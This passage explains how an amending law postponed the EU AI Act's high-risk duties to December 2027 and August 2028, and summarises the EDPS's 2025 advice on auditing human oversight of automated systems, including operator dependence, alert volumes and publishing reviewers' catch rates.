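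These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed them a few days before that date. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. For systems covered by Annex I of the Act, they apply from August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

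The EDPS published its advice in September 2025 and says the advice is not a legal interpretation. It recommends regular external audits of both the software and its operators, including how much the operators depend on the software's output and whether they have enough time and information to intervene. After a failure, it wants organisations to examine the number of alerts and the procedures before blaming the person on duty. It also discusses the principle of publishing the results of human oversight tests, which for a site with seeded cases would mean publishing its reviewers' catch rate.
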